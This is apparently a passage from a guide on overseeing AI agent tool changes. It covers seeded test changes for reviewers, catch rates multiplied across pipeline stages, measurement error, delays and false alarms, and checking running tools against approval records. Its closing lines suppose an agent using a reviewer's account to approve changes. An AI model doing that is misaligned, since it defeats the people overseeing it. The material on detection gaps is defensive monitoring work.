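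*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, revoke its access to tools and roll back its actions. The person on duty needs permission to do all this without waiting for a meeting.

### Testing whether the process works

A team can test its reviewers by adding harmless test changes to the queue. One might show a new version of the weather tool that requests a home address. The application marks the change as a test, hidden from the reviewer, so nothing new runs even if the reviewer approves it. Reviewers should know that the team runs these tests, but not which requests are tests.

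The test should also cover the steps before the review. Suppose the software detects 95% of test changes, the sorting rules send 90% of those to a person, and the reviewer catches 60% of what arrives. The whole process catches

0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60 = 51%

A team that tested only the reviewer would report 60% and miss the losses at earlier stages. To measure detection, someone has to change a tool on a test server and see whether an alert appears, rather than put a ready-made request in the queue.

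Small tests give only rough results. If reviewers catch 8 of 20 test changes, the measured rate is 40%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. More tests would narrow the range but add to the workload, so a small team may have to combine results over several months. It should spread the tests across busy and quiet days, and both early and late in sessions, because an average could hide the kind of decline that Anthropic found.

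Several other measurements help explain the catch rate:

- *Delay*, from the change to the alert and from the alert to the decision. The longest delays matter as well as the median, because a forgotten request can leave a tool blocked or a flaw unpatched.
- *False alarms*, counted separately from real changes that turn out not to matter. If reviewers see many real but unimportant changes, the remedy is a better sorting rule and not a better comparison.
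- *Wrong refusals*, in which the reviewer rejects a harmless change. A reviewer who refused everything would catch every test change and make the tools useless.
- *Time spent on each request*. An approval after two seconds suggests that nobody read the change, but a request that stayed open for an hour may only have been waiting in another window.

The team should regularly compare what is running with its approval records. It should start from the running systems, because starting from the records will miss any tool that someone installed without approval. Software can compare the fingerprints of tools and code with those on record. For a hosted model, the team can only check the name and settings and rerun the behavioral tests. For an agent working from a plan, the team can compare the agent's current permissions with those the user accepted.

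Every mismatch needs an explanation. If an alert is already waiting for an answer, the process is working, though perhaps slowly. If there was no alert, the team has found a gap in detection and should check whether other changes got through the same way. If the record shows an approval that the named reviewer doesn't remember giving, the team needs to find out whether the reviewer clicked without reading or an agent used their account.
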